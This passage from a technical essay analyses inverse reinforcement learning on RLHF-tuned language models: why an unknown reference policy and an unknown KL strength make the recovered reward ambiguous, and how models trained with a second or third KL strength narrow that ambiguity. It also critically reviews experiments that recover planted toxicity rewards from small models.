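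The positive theorem bounds the expected squared error in the reward parameters by a constant times the KL divergence between the true behaviour and the assumed model. It assumes that a single reward fits the data best and that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate the first condition and that Hong and colleagues leave the second largely unexamined. They also object to measuring error by squared distance, because two rewards can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders.

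In RLHF, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as politeness or the number of factual errors, and each response is treated as a single choice, the concavity condition holds as long as the features vary enough among the model's responses. Error in the assumed reference policy then distorts the recovered weights roughly to the extent that it correlates with the features. For example, an assumed reference that gives long responses too little probability would mainly inflate the weights on length and on anything correlated with length.

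Hong and colleagues tested their prediction in small navigation problems and a spacecraft-landing game, using both simulated biases and a policy trained to imitate ten human players. The error in the recovered reward shrank as the assumed model approached the true behaviour. But each reward had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so a wrong assumption could affect the result in few ways. Inverting a language model without assuming any reward features leaves a separate unknown for every response.

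Simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, suggest that reward inference suffers more from not knowing how an agent chooses than from the agent's irrationality. They inferred rewards from agents with various biases, in random decision problems and in a driving task. Assuming that every agent was Boltzmann-rational made the inferences much worse. The differences between biases mattered far less when the analyst knew which bias was present. In one example, a short-sighted agent heads for a nearby reward because it can't see a better one further away. An analyst who assumes the agent sees both concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

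## Which further data narrow the ambiguity, and why retraining may not reveal it

An analyst who has recovered a reward can check it by training a fresh model on it and comparing that model with the original. The reversed reward from the shop example, which gives "No" 0.58, "Yes, probably" 0.38 and "Yes, certainly" −0.28, can pass this test perfectly even though it misrepresents what the developers wanted. Other data can expose the error, in particular a second model that the developers trained on the same reward as the original but with a different strength.

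### Retraining from the assumed reference

Suppose the analyst starts the fresh model from π̂_ref and uses β̂ as the penalty weight, the same guesses that went into the inversion. The optimal policy is then proportional to

π̂_ref·exp(r̂/β̂) = π̂_ref·(π/π̂_ref) = π.

This already sums to 1, so the fresh model ends up with exactly the original policy. Both guesses cancel, however wrong they were.

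The analyst of the shop model assumed that it started at (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). Training on the reversed reward from that starting point lowers the probability of "Yes, certainly" from 0.7 to 0.529, the original model's value. The reversed reward penalizes the confident answer, but the assumed starting point gives that answer too high a probability, so the two errors offset each other.

Engineers also use this identity to transfer tuning to new models. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that treat the log ratio between a tuned model and its pre-trained model as a reward, then apply it to a newer pre-trained model without training the new one. Applying that reward to the old pre-trained model gives back the original tuned model. The algebra would work equally well if an unrelated pre-trained model replaced the old one in both steps.

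A pass still indicates that the analyst fitted a network to the recovered reward well and that a limited period of training with it was enough. But a model that simply imitates the original's text may do just as well. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that learning a reward of the form β·log p from demonstrations is equivalent to fitting the policy p directly by maximum likelihood. An imitation model is therefore a useful control.

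### Retraining from another model

Now let the analyst retrain from some policy ρ with penalty weight b. The result is proportional to

ρ·(π/π̂_ref)^(β̂/b).

The true reference and the true β affect this expression only through π, which the analyst already had. If training reaches its optimum, the analyst could have computed the outcome in advance, so the test is informative only if the choice of ρ or the comparison model adds knowledge from another source.

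The true reference supplies such knowledge. Starting from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with a weight of 1, training on the reversed reward gives about (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), whereas the original model has (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). The error is obvious because the new model outputs "No" more than three times as often as the original.

This version of the test can also detect a wrong reference that the analyst never chose explicitly. Maximum-entropy IRL, a common family of methods, often assumes that a sequence's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. For text, this amounts to assuming a uniform reference with β = 1, so the method returns log π. Retraining on log π from the shop model's true reference gives (0.32, 0.31, 0.37). The preference for "Yes, certainly" is much weaker than in the original model because the reference, which seldom gave that answer, now counts twice.

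Even retraining can miss an error in β̂, the estimated strength of the KL regularization. If π̂_ref is correct and the analyst retrains with b = β̂, the result is again π, whatever β the developers used. Only retraining with the true β would show that the recovered rewards are too large or too small.

A mismatch doesn't prove that the reward is wrong either. Suppose the analyst has the correct rewards of 0, 1 and 2 but retrains from (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The retrained model ends up at (0.02, 0.09, 0.89), far from the original, because the same reward leads to different policies from different starting points.

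The right comparison for a model retrained on the recovered reward is the model that the true reward would produce from the same starting model with the same KL weight. If the two assign the same probability to every response, the recovered and true rewards differ only by a constant per prompt, provided the starting model gives every response some probability. Experimenters who planted the reward can make this comparison, but an outsider can't unless the developers happen to have trained a second model on the same reward from a starting point the outsider knows.

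Retraining from a model close to the assumed reference is little better than retraining from the assumed reference. Chijiwa and colleagues prove that if two starting models differ by a KL divergence of at most ε, the models tuned from them with the same reward differ by at most a multiple of √ε. The proof assumes a bound on how much the reward can raise any one probability relative to the starting model. They treat each next token as a separate choice, and the bound may be modest in that setting, but it can be enormous for whole responses. If training raises a response's log-probability by 20 nats, the response becomes almost 500 million times as probable.

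### A second model with a different strength

Suppose the developers trained two models from the same reference on the same reward, with strengths β₁ and β₂. For each model, log π equals log π_ref + r/β plus a constant per prompt. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the reference:

log π₁ − log π₂ = r·(1/β₁ − 1/β₂) + a constant per prompt.

An analyst who knows the two strengths can divide by the bracket and obtain the reward without having seen the reference policy. In the shop example, let the second model have β = 0.5:

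| Response | π with β = 1 | π with β = 0.5 | log π(0.5) − log π(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.179 | 0.037 | −1.586 |
| "Yes, probably" | 0.292 | 0.163 | −0.586 |
| "Yes, certainly" | 0.529 | 0.801 | 0.414 |

The last column rises in steps of exactly 1, like the true reward. The ordinary inversion is a special case of this result, because a model trained with an infinitely large β would be identical to the reference model.

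The two models also reveal the reference. It is proportional to π₁·exp(−r/β₁), which here gives back (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

If the strengths are unknown, so is the size of the bracket, and the analyst can recover the reward only up to scale. The bracket's sign depends on which model had the smaller β. An analyst who gets this wrong for the two shop models recovers rewards of 0, −1 and −2, which fit both models perfectly with a reference of about (0.006, 0.069, 0.925). Knowing which model was tuned more strongly rules this out.

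The reference is then no longer free. It has to satisfy

log π_ref = log π₁ + t·(log π₁ − log π₂) + a constant per prompt

for some positive number t, where π₁ is the model with the larger β. With only one model, any reference would fit. With two, a single number per prompt remains to be found, or a single number overall if the strengths did not vary between prompts. The analyst's guess of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) now fails. From "No" to "Yes, probably" to "Yes, certainly", log π₁ − log π₂ changes in equal steps, so log π_ref − log π₁ must do so as well. For the guessed reference the steps are 0.20 and 0.66. The second model thus exposes an error that retraining from the assumed reference could never have revealed.

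Measurement errors distort the recovered reward more when the two KL-penalty strengths are closer together. With β of 1 and 0.5, an error of 0.1 nats in the difference of log-probabilities becomes an error of 0.1 in the reward. With β of 1 and 0.9, the same error becomes 0.9 in the reward, nearly as large as the gap between neighbouring answers.

### What a third model adds

Everything so far assumes that the two models share a reference and a reward and that both reached their optimum. Two models can't confirm this, because some reward could explain any difference between their log-probabilities. A third model trained with a different KL penalty strength allows a check. If the assumptions hold, log π₁ − log π₂ and log π₁ − log π₃ are both multiples of the same reward, apart from constants, so the gaps between responses in one must be proportional to the gaps in the other.

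If a third shop model has β = 2, log π₁ − log π₃ rises by 0.5 from each answer to the next, which is proportional to the steps of 1 and 1 in the table. If the third model had instead started from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the steps would have been −0.01 and 0.79, and the analyst would know that an assumption had failed, but not which one.

Checkpoints from a single training run might replace separately trained models if training passed through policies that are optimal for successively smaller β. With three checkpoints, the analyst could test that condition too.

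The check cannot detect a reference that already leaned towards the reward, meaning one proportional to π_ref·exp(c·r), because the differences stay proportional. For the same reason, adding more models with unknown strengths does not determine t. One can move the reference along the direction of the reward and adjust the values of 1/β to match, as long as every 1/β stays positive.

### Pairs of models that reveal less

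A second model doesn't help if it differs in the wrong respect. Suppose the developers trained two models on the same reward with the same β but from different references, ρ₁ and ρ₂. Subtracting now removes the reward:

log π₁ − log π₂ = log ρ₁ − log ρ₂ + a constant per prompt.

Comparing the two models shows how their references differed, but nothing about what the developers rewarded. As with a single model, any reward can fit if the references are chosen to suit it. For example, if the second shop model starts from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), training takes it to (0.04, 0.17, 0.78). Rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the reverse of the true rewards, still fit both models if they started at about (0.04, 0.16, 0.80) and (0.01, 0.07, 0.92). The pair can refute a guess about both references, but not if the guess is wrong by the same factors in both.

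If both the reference models and the KL penalty strengths differ, the difference in log-probabilities includes the difference between the references as well as the reward, so the recovered reward again contains the reference error.

Two models with the same reference and the same β but different rewards are more useful. Their log-probabilities differ by (r₁ − r₂)/β, up to a constant for each prompt, so an analyst can learn what one set of developers rewarded more than the other did without knowing the reference model.

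### What the theorems on several environments cover

The best-known results on using more than one agent concern a different ambiguity, shaping. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch consider two agents that have the same reward but face different transition probabilities or discount future rewards at different rates. Subtracting the agents' equations removes the reward and leaves linear equations for the two value functions (the expected future reward in each state). If the environments differ enough, the solution is unique up to a constant, and so is the reward.

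*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable condition for "differ enough". With S states, the linear system has 2S unknown values, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the system's matrix has rank 2S − 1.

In text, this would show where in a response the reward arrived. Of the two schemes for the shop model, one gives the whole reward with the last word, and the other gives 1 for "Yes" and then 0 or 1 for the last word. Without discounting, both lead to the same policy, in which the first word is "Yes" 82 per cent of the time. If the developers also trained a model that halves the value of everything after the first word, it would say "Yes" 68 per cent of the time under the first scheme and 78 per cent under the second, so this model's behaviour would distinguish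 the schemes.

That calculation requires knowing the reference model, which the theorems do not provide. They assume an entropy bonus with the same known weight for both agents. For two RLHF models with the same reference and β, they therefore identify only the sum r + β·log π_ref. To separate the developers' reward r from this sum, the analyst still needs the reference model or a model trained with a different β.

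Rolland and colleagues show that an analyst cannot identify the reward up to a single constant, however many experts they observe, if part of the state changes independently of what the agent does, as the weather or the stock market might. This result carries over directly to language models because the prompt stays the same whatever the model writes. The constant for each prompt therefore remains unknown however many models the analyst observes.

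Even where the rank condition holds, small errors can lead to a reward that produces poor behaviour in a new environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct an example with two states, whose true rewards are 1 and 0. In the first environment, the agent's actions have no effect on the next state, and in the second they have almost none. The experts' behaviour is therefore nearly optimal for the true reward multiplied by −1. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a policy trained on this negated reward falls about 4.81 short of the optimum, on a scale where earning 1 at every step is worth 10.

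Something similar happens in the retraining test, where the reversed reward fits all the behaviour the analyst has seen and fails only under new conditions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle that measures how different two environments are, and their upper bound on the transfer error grows as the angle shrinks. For language models trained with different KL penalty strengths, the gap between 1/β₁ and 1/β₂ plays a similar role.

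*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose which environment the expert acts in next. In random mazes, a version of this method was as accurate with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes was with 100. It often chose mazes with unreachable goals, because an expert who wanders at random there shows that the reachable squares are all worth the same. Language models offer a similar opportunity, because on prompts where the developers rewarded all responses equally, the tuned model still matches its reference, apart from side effects of training on other prompts. The analyst would need independent grounds for believing that the reward was flat on those prompts.

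Villin and colleagues test only small environments with finitely many states, and their main results assume the learner knows the strength of the entropy bonus. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) extends the idea of using several environments to games in which one player's choices create the environments another player faces.

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply these theorems to language models with an unknown reference or strength. The closest is *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), which tests its method in grid worlds and on fine-tuning a language model. The method assumes a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward. It keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every limit, so the set can only shrink as demonstrators are added.

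Such a limit helps determine the direction of the reward. The shop model earns 1.35 on average where the best answer earns 2, a shortfall of 0.65. Under the reversed rewards of 2, 1 and 0, its shortfall would be 1.35, so an analyst who knew that the limit was 0.65 could reject those rewards. The analyst also has to fix the overall size of the reward, as Kim and colleagues do, because reversed rewards of 0.5, 0.25 and 0 would satisfy the limit.

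For an RLHF model of unknown origin, the shortfall is hard to bound. At the optimum, it is at most β·log(1/π_ref(y*)), where y* is the response with the highest reward. This bound depends on the same two unknowns, β and π_ref, and it is loose for long responses because each has a tiny probability under π_ref.

### Bounds over a set of candidate references

Often there is no second model, but the analyst can name a few plausible references, such as several releases of the same base model. The analyst can then invert the tuned model once with each candidate and report the range of results. For two responses y₁ and y₂, candidate ρ gives the reward gap

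β̂·[log(π(y₁|x)/π(y₂|x)) − log(ρ(y₁|x)/ρ(y₂|x))].

If the true reference is among the candidates and the gap has the same sign for all of them, that sign determines which of the two responses has the higher reward, whatever the strength of the KL penalty.

Suppose the candidates for the shop model are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). With β̂ = 1, the reward for "Yes, certainly" is higher than the reward for "No" by 2 under the first candidate and by 1.37 under the second, so the developers rewarded the confident answer more in either case. If β could be anywhere between 0.5 and 2, the difference could be anywhere from 0.69 to 4, which is still positive. If (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) is also a candidate, the difference at β̂ = 1 could be as low as −0.86, so we can no longer be certain which answer was rewarded more.

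Mixtures of the candidates' probabilities don't widen the range, because the odds a mixture gives to two responses always lie between the odds the candidates give. The odds from models made by averaging weights may fall outside that range, so the analyst should invert with those models separately.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) provides a general way to act on such a range. Its framework applies to any set of rewards that fit the evidence, though the paper doesn't address unknown references. Lazzati and Metelli object to the usual practice of picking one reward from the set and treating it as the truth. They instead choose the answer whose worst possible error over the whole set is smallest, and they use the size of that error to measure how uninformative the evidence is for the task.

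With the first two candidates, this rule estimates the gap between "Yes, certainly" and "No" as the midpoint, 1.69, which can be wrong by at most 0.31. With all three candidates, the estimate is 0.57, which can be wrong by up to 1.43. None of the three references implies a gap of 0.57. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the most robust answer may lie outside the set of rewards that fit the evidence, although most earlier work looked inside it.

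For long responses, the range can become too wide to be useful. An analyst can limit this by comparing responses that begin with the same words. The candidates may assign different probabilities to the shared opening, but those differences cancel in the gap, so only the tokens after the opening affect it.

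## Experiments with planted rewards: recovering a toxicity penalty from small models

Checking a recovered reward requires knowing the original. Experimenters therefore plant a reward by training a model on one they chose, then recover a reward from text and compare the two. A group at Imperial College London has done this in one paper from 2024 and two from October 2025, mostly with a penalty for toxic language. The group uses pairs of texts rather than log-probabilities. In each pair, one text represents the tuned model and the other represents the model before tuning, and the group looks for a reward that scores the first text higher.

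### What a pair of texts can reveal

Suppose an analyst gives the same prompt to the tuned model π and to a baseline model π_B. Two texts a and b can then arise in two ways. Either the tuned model wrote a and the baseline wrote b, with probability π(a)·π_B(b), or the reverse happened, with probability π(b)·π_B(a). Among all such pairs, the share in which the tuned model wrote a is

π(a)·π_B(b) / (π(a)·π_B(b) + π(b)·π_B(a)) = σ(s(a) − s(b)), where s(y) = log(π(y)/π_B(y)).

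This has the form of the Bradley–Terry model, with the log ratio as the score. If the analyst fits σ(α·(R(a) − R(b))) to enough pairs, with a fixed number α and a flexible enough R, the result approaches

R(y) = (1/α)·log(π(y)/π_B(y)) + a constant per prompt.

This is the ordinary inversion, with the baseline as the assumed reference and 1/α as β̂. It works from sampled text, so it doesn't require log-probabilities, but it still requires the right reference and strength.

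Individual pairs are noisy even when the baseline is right. In the shop example, the tuned model gives the answer with the lower true reward in 15 per cent of pairs and the same answer as the reference in another 28 per cent. Where the answers differ, ranking them by true reward would favour the tuned model's answer only 79 per cent of the time, so accuracy well below 100 per cent on these pairs is not a sign of failure.

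### Max-margin IRL on two Pythia models

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used two small open Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, both already fine-tuned on helpful and harmless dialogue. The planted reward was the negative of a toxicity classifier's score. The researchers trained the models using PPO with a KL penalty whose initial weight, β, was 0.035 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger. The learning rate and the number of steps (600 and 12,000) also differed, so comparing the two models doesn't show the effect of changing β.

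Their recovery method is a form of maximum-margin IRL, which looks for a reward that puts the expert's behaviour ahead of the alternatives by a clear margin. The recovered reward is a linear function of the base model's internal representation of a text, R̂(o) = w·h(o) + b. For a preferred text o⁺ and a dispreferred text o⁻, let x = R̂(o⁺) − R̂(o⁻). The loss is

L(x) = −x if x > 0, and −2x if x < 0.

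The objective penalizes a pair in the wrong order twice as much as it rewards the same gap in the right order. In the main experiments, the penalty factor was 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger, with minimum margins of the same size.

The printed loss depends only on differences between rewards, so it doesn't determine their absolute level. The loss also keeps falling as the weights grow, unless something caps the gap between rewards, so the size of the recovered rewards depends on when training stops. The calculation uses neither β nor any probability under the reference policy.

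A toy experiment applied the method to the models' own output. A 70M model learned to complete short sentences with an adjective, and reinforcement learning then penalized toxic adjectives. Of 500 completions, 151 were toxic before the reinforcement learning and none were toxic after it. The researchers paired the tuned model's non-toxic completions with the earlier model's toxic ones and recovered a reward with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.92, which implies 79 per cent accuracy on the balanced sample. Toxicity labels helped by determining which completions entered the pairs.

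### Labelled comments in place of the model's own text

The main experiment seems not to have used the tuned model's text at all. The method section describes pairs of outputs from the tuned and base models, but the experimental section describes 2,000 comments from Jigsaw, a collection of online comments that people labelled for toxicity. Each epoch drew 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic comments from a pool of 1,500, and the other 500 served as a test set. Toxic comments stood in for text from before RLHF, and non-toxic comments for text from after it.

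If the code follows this description, the recovered reward is a toxicity classifier trained on human labels and contains no information about the policy. The result would have been the same if PPO had failed or never been run.

Joselowitz and colleagues report that the recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic comments with an accuracy of 84.15 per cent for the 70M model and 88.52 per cent for the 410M model. The results in their appendix imply lower accuracies. The 70M model's reward correctly classifies 50 per cent of the toxic test comments and 99.2 per cent of the non-toxic ones, which gives an accuracy of 74.6 per cent. For the 410M model, the rates are 95.2 per cent and 74.0 per cent, which give an accuracy of 84.6 per cent.

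Accuracy on human labels is the wrong target for reward recovery. PPO trained the policy on the classifier's scores, not the labels, so a faithful copy would repeat the planted reward's mistakes. Both recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the planted one, which the paper presents as a success, but part of this advantage may come from a stricter cut-off. The larger model's reward flagged about 61 per cent of the test comments as toxic, while the planted reward flagged only 36 per cent. The right cut-off can't be recovered from the policy, because the policy doesn't determine the level of the rewards.

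In an earlier version of the experiment, the smaller model's accuracy on the labels rose over 30 epochs, while the correlation between the recovered and planted rewards stayed low and unstable. Editing a single comment also changed the two rewards by different amounts. Deleting an insult from a complaint about Wikipedia edits raised the planted reward from 1.28 to 4.13, but raised the smaller model's recovered reward only from 1.37 to 1.39. Rewording a polite notice about article deletion barely changed the planted reward (5.21 and 5.28), but the recovered rewards fell from 14.29 to 6.62 and from 18.28 to 7.75.

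The appendix also describes rewards recovered from RLHF runs that had barely reduced toxicity. On the test comments, the reward from the 70M run classified everything as non-toxic, and the reward from the 410M run identified 18.4 per cent of the toxic comments. Joselowitz and colleagues treat this as a breakdown of the method, but the result for the smaller model could also be considered roughly correct. The recovered reward gave a sample of comments scores between 422 and 429, with no clear relation to toxicity. If training hardly changed the model, the log ratio is close to zero everywhere, and a faithful method should find no preference about toxicity. The high level of the scores is not meaningful, and the result looks like a failure only because the test classifies comments by whether their score is above or below zero.

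#### Do the 60 reward models show non-identifiability?

Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward model from each of 60 epochs and found that several were about equally accurate but assigned rewards of very different magnitudes. They present this as evidence of non-identifiability. Most of this non-identifiability may be harmless ambiguity of scale, since snapshots of one run can differ simply because the weights kept growing.

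Repeated runs with identical settings varied much more, with accuracies from below 30 per cent to above 80 per cent for the smaller model. An accuracy of 30 per cent on a balanced test means that the reward mostly ranks toxic comments above non-toxic ones, since a badly placed cut-off alone would give about 50 per cent. The low-accuracy runs failed to fit the data, and according to the paper the method has no guarantee of convergence. This differs from non-identifiability in the theorems, which concerns rewards that explain the same behaviour equally well.

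The researchers then retrained the models on the recovered rewards. The retrained 70M model produced toxic continuations on 3.49 per cent of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings from the web. It was less toxic than the original RLHF model on all three measures. For the 410M model, the original RLHF run did best, at 23.49 per cent, and the retrained model did slightly worse, though still better than before RLHF. A good toxicity classifier from any source could have produced these reductions. If the aim is to recover the reward that produced the original model, the 70M model's lower toxicity is also a mismatch.

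### Extra weight on misclassified pairs

The two later papers use text generated by the models as training data. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tuned four models of 135 to 410 million parameters with PPO, using a public toxicity classifier as the planted reward and a KL penalty against the base model. They then gave toxic prompts to the base and tuned versions of each model, collected 20,000 pairs of completions, and always marked the tuned model's completion as preferred. The baseline was therefore the true reference model. They do not report the value of β.

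Their method, failure-aware IRL, concentrates on failures, the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores as near ties. The reward is R = R_D + R_F, where R_D is trained on all pairs and R_F learns corrections from failures only. In the max-margin version, the loss for each pair is max(0, M − Δ), where Δ is how much higher the reward scores the preferred text and M is the required margin, which is larger for failures. The max-entropy version uses the Bradley–Terry loss with 1/α = 1, but gives failures a smaller 1/α or a greater weight. The method can identify failures from Δ alone or from toxicity labels. The extra weight on failures starts at 10 and decays during training.

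Patel and colleagues offer a proof that these stricter demands shrink the set of rewards that fit the data, and conclude that the method reduces non-identifiability. For the max-margin version, the proof is correct, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds because every ranking of texts that was possible before is still possible. If a linear reward leads by at least M on every pair, multiplying it by M_fail/M makes it lead by at least M_fail, so the rescaled reward satisfies the stricter demands and ranks texts the same way. A penalty on large weights would discourage this rescaling, but the theorem doesn't rely on one.

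The max-entropy version of the theorem compares the rewards whose loss stays below a fixed threshold. The proof works if failures get a greater weight, but the result means little, because doubling the loss on every pair would also shrink this set without giving the analyst any new information about the reward. The proof is invalid for failures with a smaller 1/α, because it assumes that a smaller 1/α always raises a pair's loss. The loss actually falls when a reward ranks the pair correctly.

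A smaller set of rewards is also no better if it excludes the true one. In the shop example, the tuned model sometimes says "No" where the reference says "Yes, certainly", even though the true reward scores "No" lower. A method that treats such pairs as failures pushes the recovered reward towards scoring "No" higher. With enough samples, the same two answers also appear the other way round, so no reward can score the tuned model's answer higher in every pair.

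#### Classification improves while fidelity falls

To compare recovered and planted rewards, Patel and colleagues use STARC, a distance between rewards that ignores shaping and scale, like the one in Skalse and Abate's theorems on sensitivity. For finished texts, they subtract the average score from each set of scores, divide by the sum of the absolute values, and add up the absolute differences. The result is 0 if the rewards agree up to level and scale and 2 if they are exact opposites. These are their results for Pythia 410M, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen preferred text outscores a randomly chosen dispreferred one and F1 is a combined measure of precision and recall:

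| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin IRL | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Max-entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware max-margin, with labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware max-entropy, with labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware max-margin, no labels | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware max-entropy, no labels | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

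According to the paper's text, the label-free variant achieved the lowest STARC error, but in the table the label-free variants have the highest errors, although they also have the best F1 scores. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a STARC distance of 0.628 would correspond to a correlation of 0.80 with the planted reward, and a distance of 0.850 to a correlation of 0.64. Toxicity scores are unlikely to be normal, so these correlations are only rough estimates.

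The label-free rows matter most because an auditor of someone else's model would have no labels for a reward they hadn't yet discovered. These rows suggest that treating failures more strictly made the recovered reward a better classifier but a less accurate copy of the planted reward. For the max-entropy version, the algebra of paired text may explain this. The ordinary loss estimates the log ratio, and a smaller 1/α on selected pairs pulls the estimate away from that ratio.

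The claim that the failure-aware methods are more stable does not match the table either. Their margin of error on STARC is between 0.007 and 0.037, compared with 0.002 or 0.003 for the two standard methods. An appendix also gives a different formula for STARC, the mean squared error after rescaling and shifting the planted reward. That formula is flawed because its result depends on the scale of the recovered reward. The main formula is flawed too, because it removes one overall average, while a policy determines the reward only up to a separate constant for each prompt.

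Another appendix varies the share of pairs in which the base model's completion was toxic and the tuned model's was not. With few such pairs, all methods recovered the reward poorly, and failure-aware IRL did no better than the others, or slightly worse. All methods improved as the share rose, and failure-aware IRL improved fastest. Patel and colleagues recommend making sure that a dataset contains enough such pairs. This is reasonable if the auditor knows that the reward concerned toxicity. An auditor who doesn't know this has no basis for selecting pairs, and selecting them on a suspicion of toxicity would partly build that suspicion into the data.

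When Patel and colleagues retrained a 360-million-parameter model, the failure-aware reward reduced toxic output to about 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for standard IRL and 4 per cent for the planted reward. Comparing results with the planted reward is appropriate, but a toxicity rate measures only one aspect of behaviour. They did not vary the baseline or β, so the experiment tests the estimation but not the assumptions.

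### A posterior over rewards

In *The Alignment Auditor*, the other paper of October 2025, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimated the uncertainty in a recovered reward using Bayesian IRL, which returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. They tested it on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, again using a toxicity classifier as the main planted reward and KL-regularized PPO to train them. The dispreferred texts came from each model's own starting checkpoint.

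The reward is R(o) = θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is a fixed numerical representation of the text and θ is a list of weights. Bou and colleagues start by assuming that each weight is normally distributed around zero. They update this belief on each pair using the Bradley–Terry model, σ(α·θ·(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻))), where α is a fixed number they call a temperature. The exact posterior has no closed form, so they approximate it with an independent normal distribution for each weight. They divide the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the starting belief for the next.

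Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance, here the sum of the log variances. For Llama-3.2-1B, this value was −196 after a single-round fit and −897 after five rounds, while accuracy on pairs hardly changed (76.0 and 75.2 per cent). They conclude that the sequential procedure made the reward much more identifiable.

This model represents text with 2,048 numbers. If the reward has one weight for each, the drop of 701 means that the typical variance shrank by only 29 per cent and the typical standard deviation by 16 per cent. Splitting the data into rounds adds no information, because an exact Bayesian calculation gives the same posterior whether the pairs arrive together or in five batches. Any difference not explained by the amount of data therefore comes from the approximation.

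The accuracy and calibration figures are also hard to reconcile. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, was 0.053 for pairs after five rounds. Each wrongly ranked pair contributes at least 0.25, so with an error rate of 24.8 per cent the score should be at least 0.062. The two figures must come from differently processed predictions, perhaps because the researchers rescaled the probabilities before measuring calibration.

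#### What the uncertainty checks detect

Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and tested whether posterior uncertainty was higher for the resulting completions. The variance of the reward distinguished marked from unmarked completions with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier's output. The variance also correlated at 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data.

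This makes the variance useful for flagging unusual text. But its connection with distance is largely built into the method, because the variance of a linear reward is Σσ_j²·φ_j(o)², which grows as a text's features move away from the average. The variance therefore may not reveal a wrong baseline, which would distort the rewards of familiar and unfamiliar texts alike.

Retraining was a more demanding check. PPO with the mean reward from the first round produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic words but had no meaningful content. Rewards from the later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the planted reward did. Retraining can therefore expose a badly estimated reward. Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the narrower posterior, but it must have come from a better posterior mean, because PPO used only the mean.

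They also extended the method beyond toxicity by planting a helpfulness reward. The recovered reward ranked 72.5 per cent of pairs correctly with the one-billion-parameter model and 72.9 per cent with the eight-billion-parameter one. They did not vary the baseline, β or α in any of these experiments.

### How a posterior contracts around a wrong reward

Bou and colleagues treat a shrinking posterior as evidence that the analyst is resolving the ambiguity, and suggest that an expanding one would flag conflicting data or a misspecified reward. Under their model, however, it can't expand if each round's fit reaches its optimum. At that point, the variance of each weight satisfies

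1/σ²_new = 1/σ²_old + the average curvature of the loss from the new pairs.

The curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss is never negative, whatever the pairs contain. For one pair, it is α²·p·(1 − p)·(φ_j(o⁺) − φ_j(o⁻))², where p is the predicted probability that the first text wins, and it is largest at p = 0.5. Randomly labelled pairs would keep the predictions near 0.5, so the posterior would narrow at least as quickly as with informative pairs, but around a reward of roughly zero.

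A wrong baseline gives the posterior a definite but wrong centre. By the formula for paired text, the centre approaches

r/(αβ) + (1/α)·log(π_ref/π_B),

up to a constant per prompt, or the closest match that a linear reward allows. The second term is the reference error. More pairs reduce the sampling noise around this sum and leave the sum itself unchanged.

Take the tuned shop model and the wrong baseline (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), with α = 1. The true reward of "Yes, certainly" is 2 units above that of "No". With an almost flat starting belief, and a typical sample, the posterior for this difference would be approximately as follows:

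| Pairs | Centre | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.86 | −1.74 to 0.01 |
| 1,000 | −0.86 | −1.14 to −0.59 |
| 10,000 | −0.86 | −0.95 to −0.77 |

With 100 pairs, the analyst can't quite rule out that the two answers earn the same reward, but with 10,000 the analyst becomes almost certain of the opposite of the true preference.

A wrong α, like a wrong β̂, affects only the scale of the recovered rewards. The likelihood contains α and θ only as a product, so a large α with small rewards fits the pairs as well as a small α with large rewards. The posterior favors one scale because the analyst fixed α in advance, and its width doesn't include uncertainty about that choice. Putting a probability distribution on α and on a set of candidate baselines would include uncertainty about both, though doing so for the baseline requires text from each candidate.

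Accuracy wouldn't reliably expose a wrong baseline either. With the true reference, the best possible accuracy for the shop model is 71 per cent, counting ties as half. With a baseline of (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), it rises to 84 per cent because the two models' answers are easier to tell apart. The recovered gap between "Yes, certainly" and "No" also grows, from 2 to 3.9. Real texts contain many more clues to which model wrote them, including length, formatting and recurring phrases, so a reward fitted against an unrelated baseline could look more accurate because it had learned to recognize those clues.

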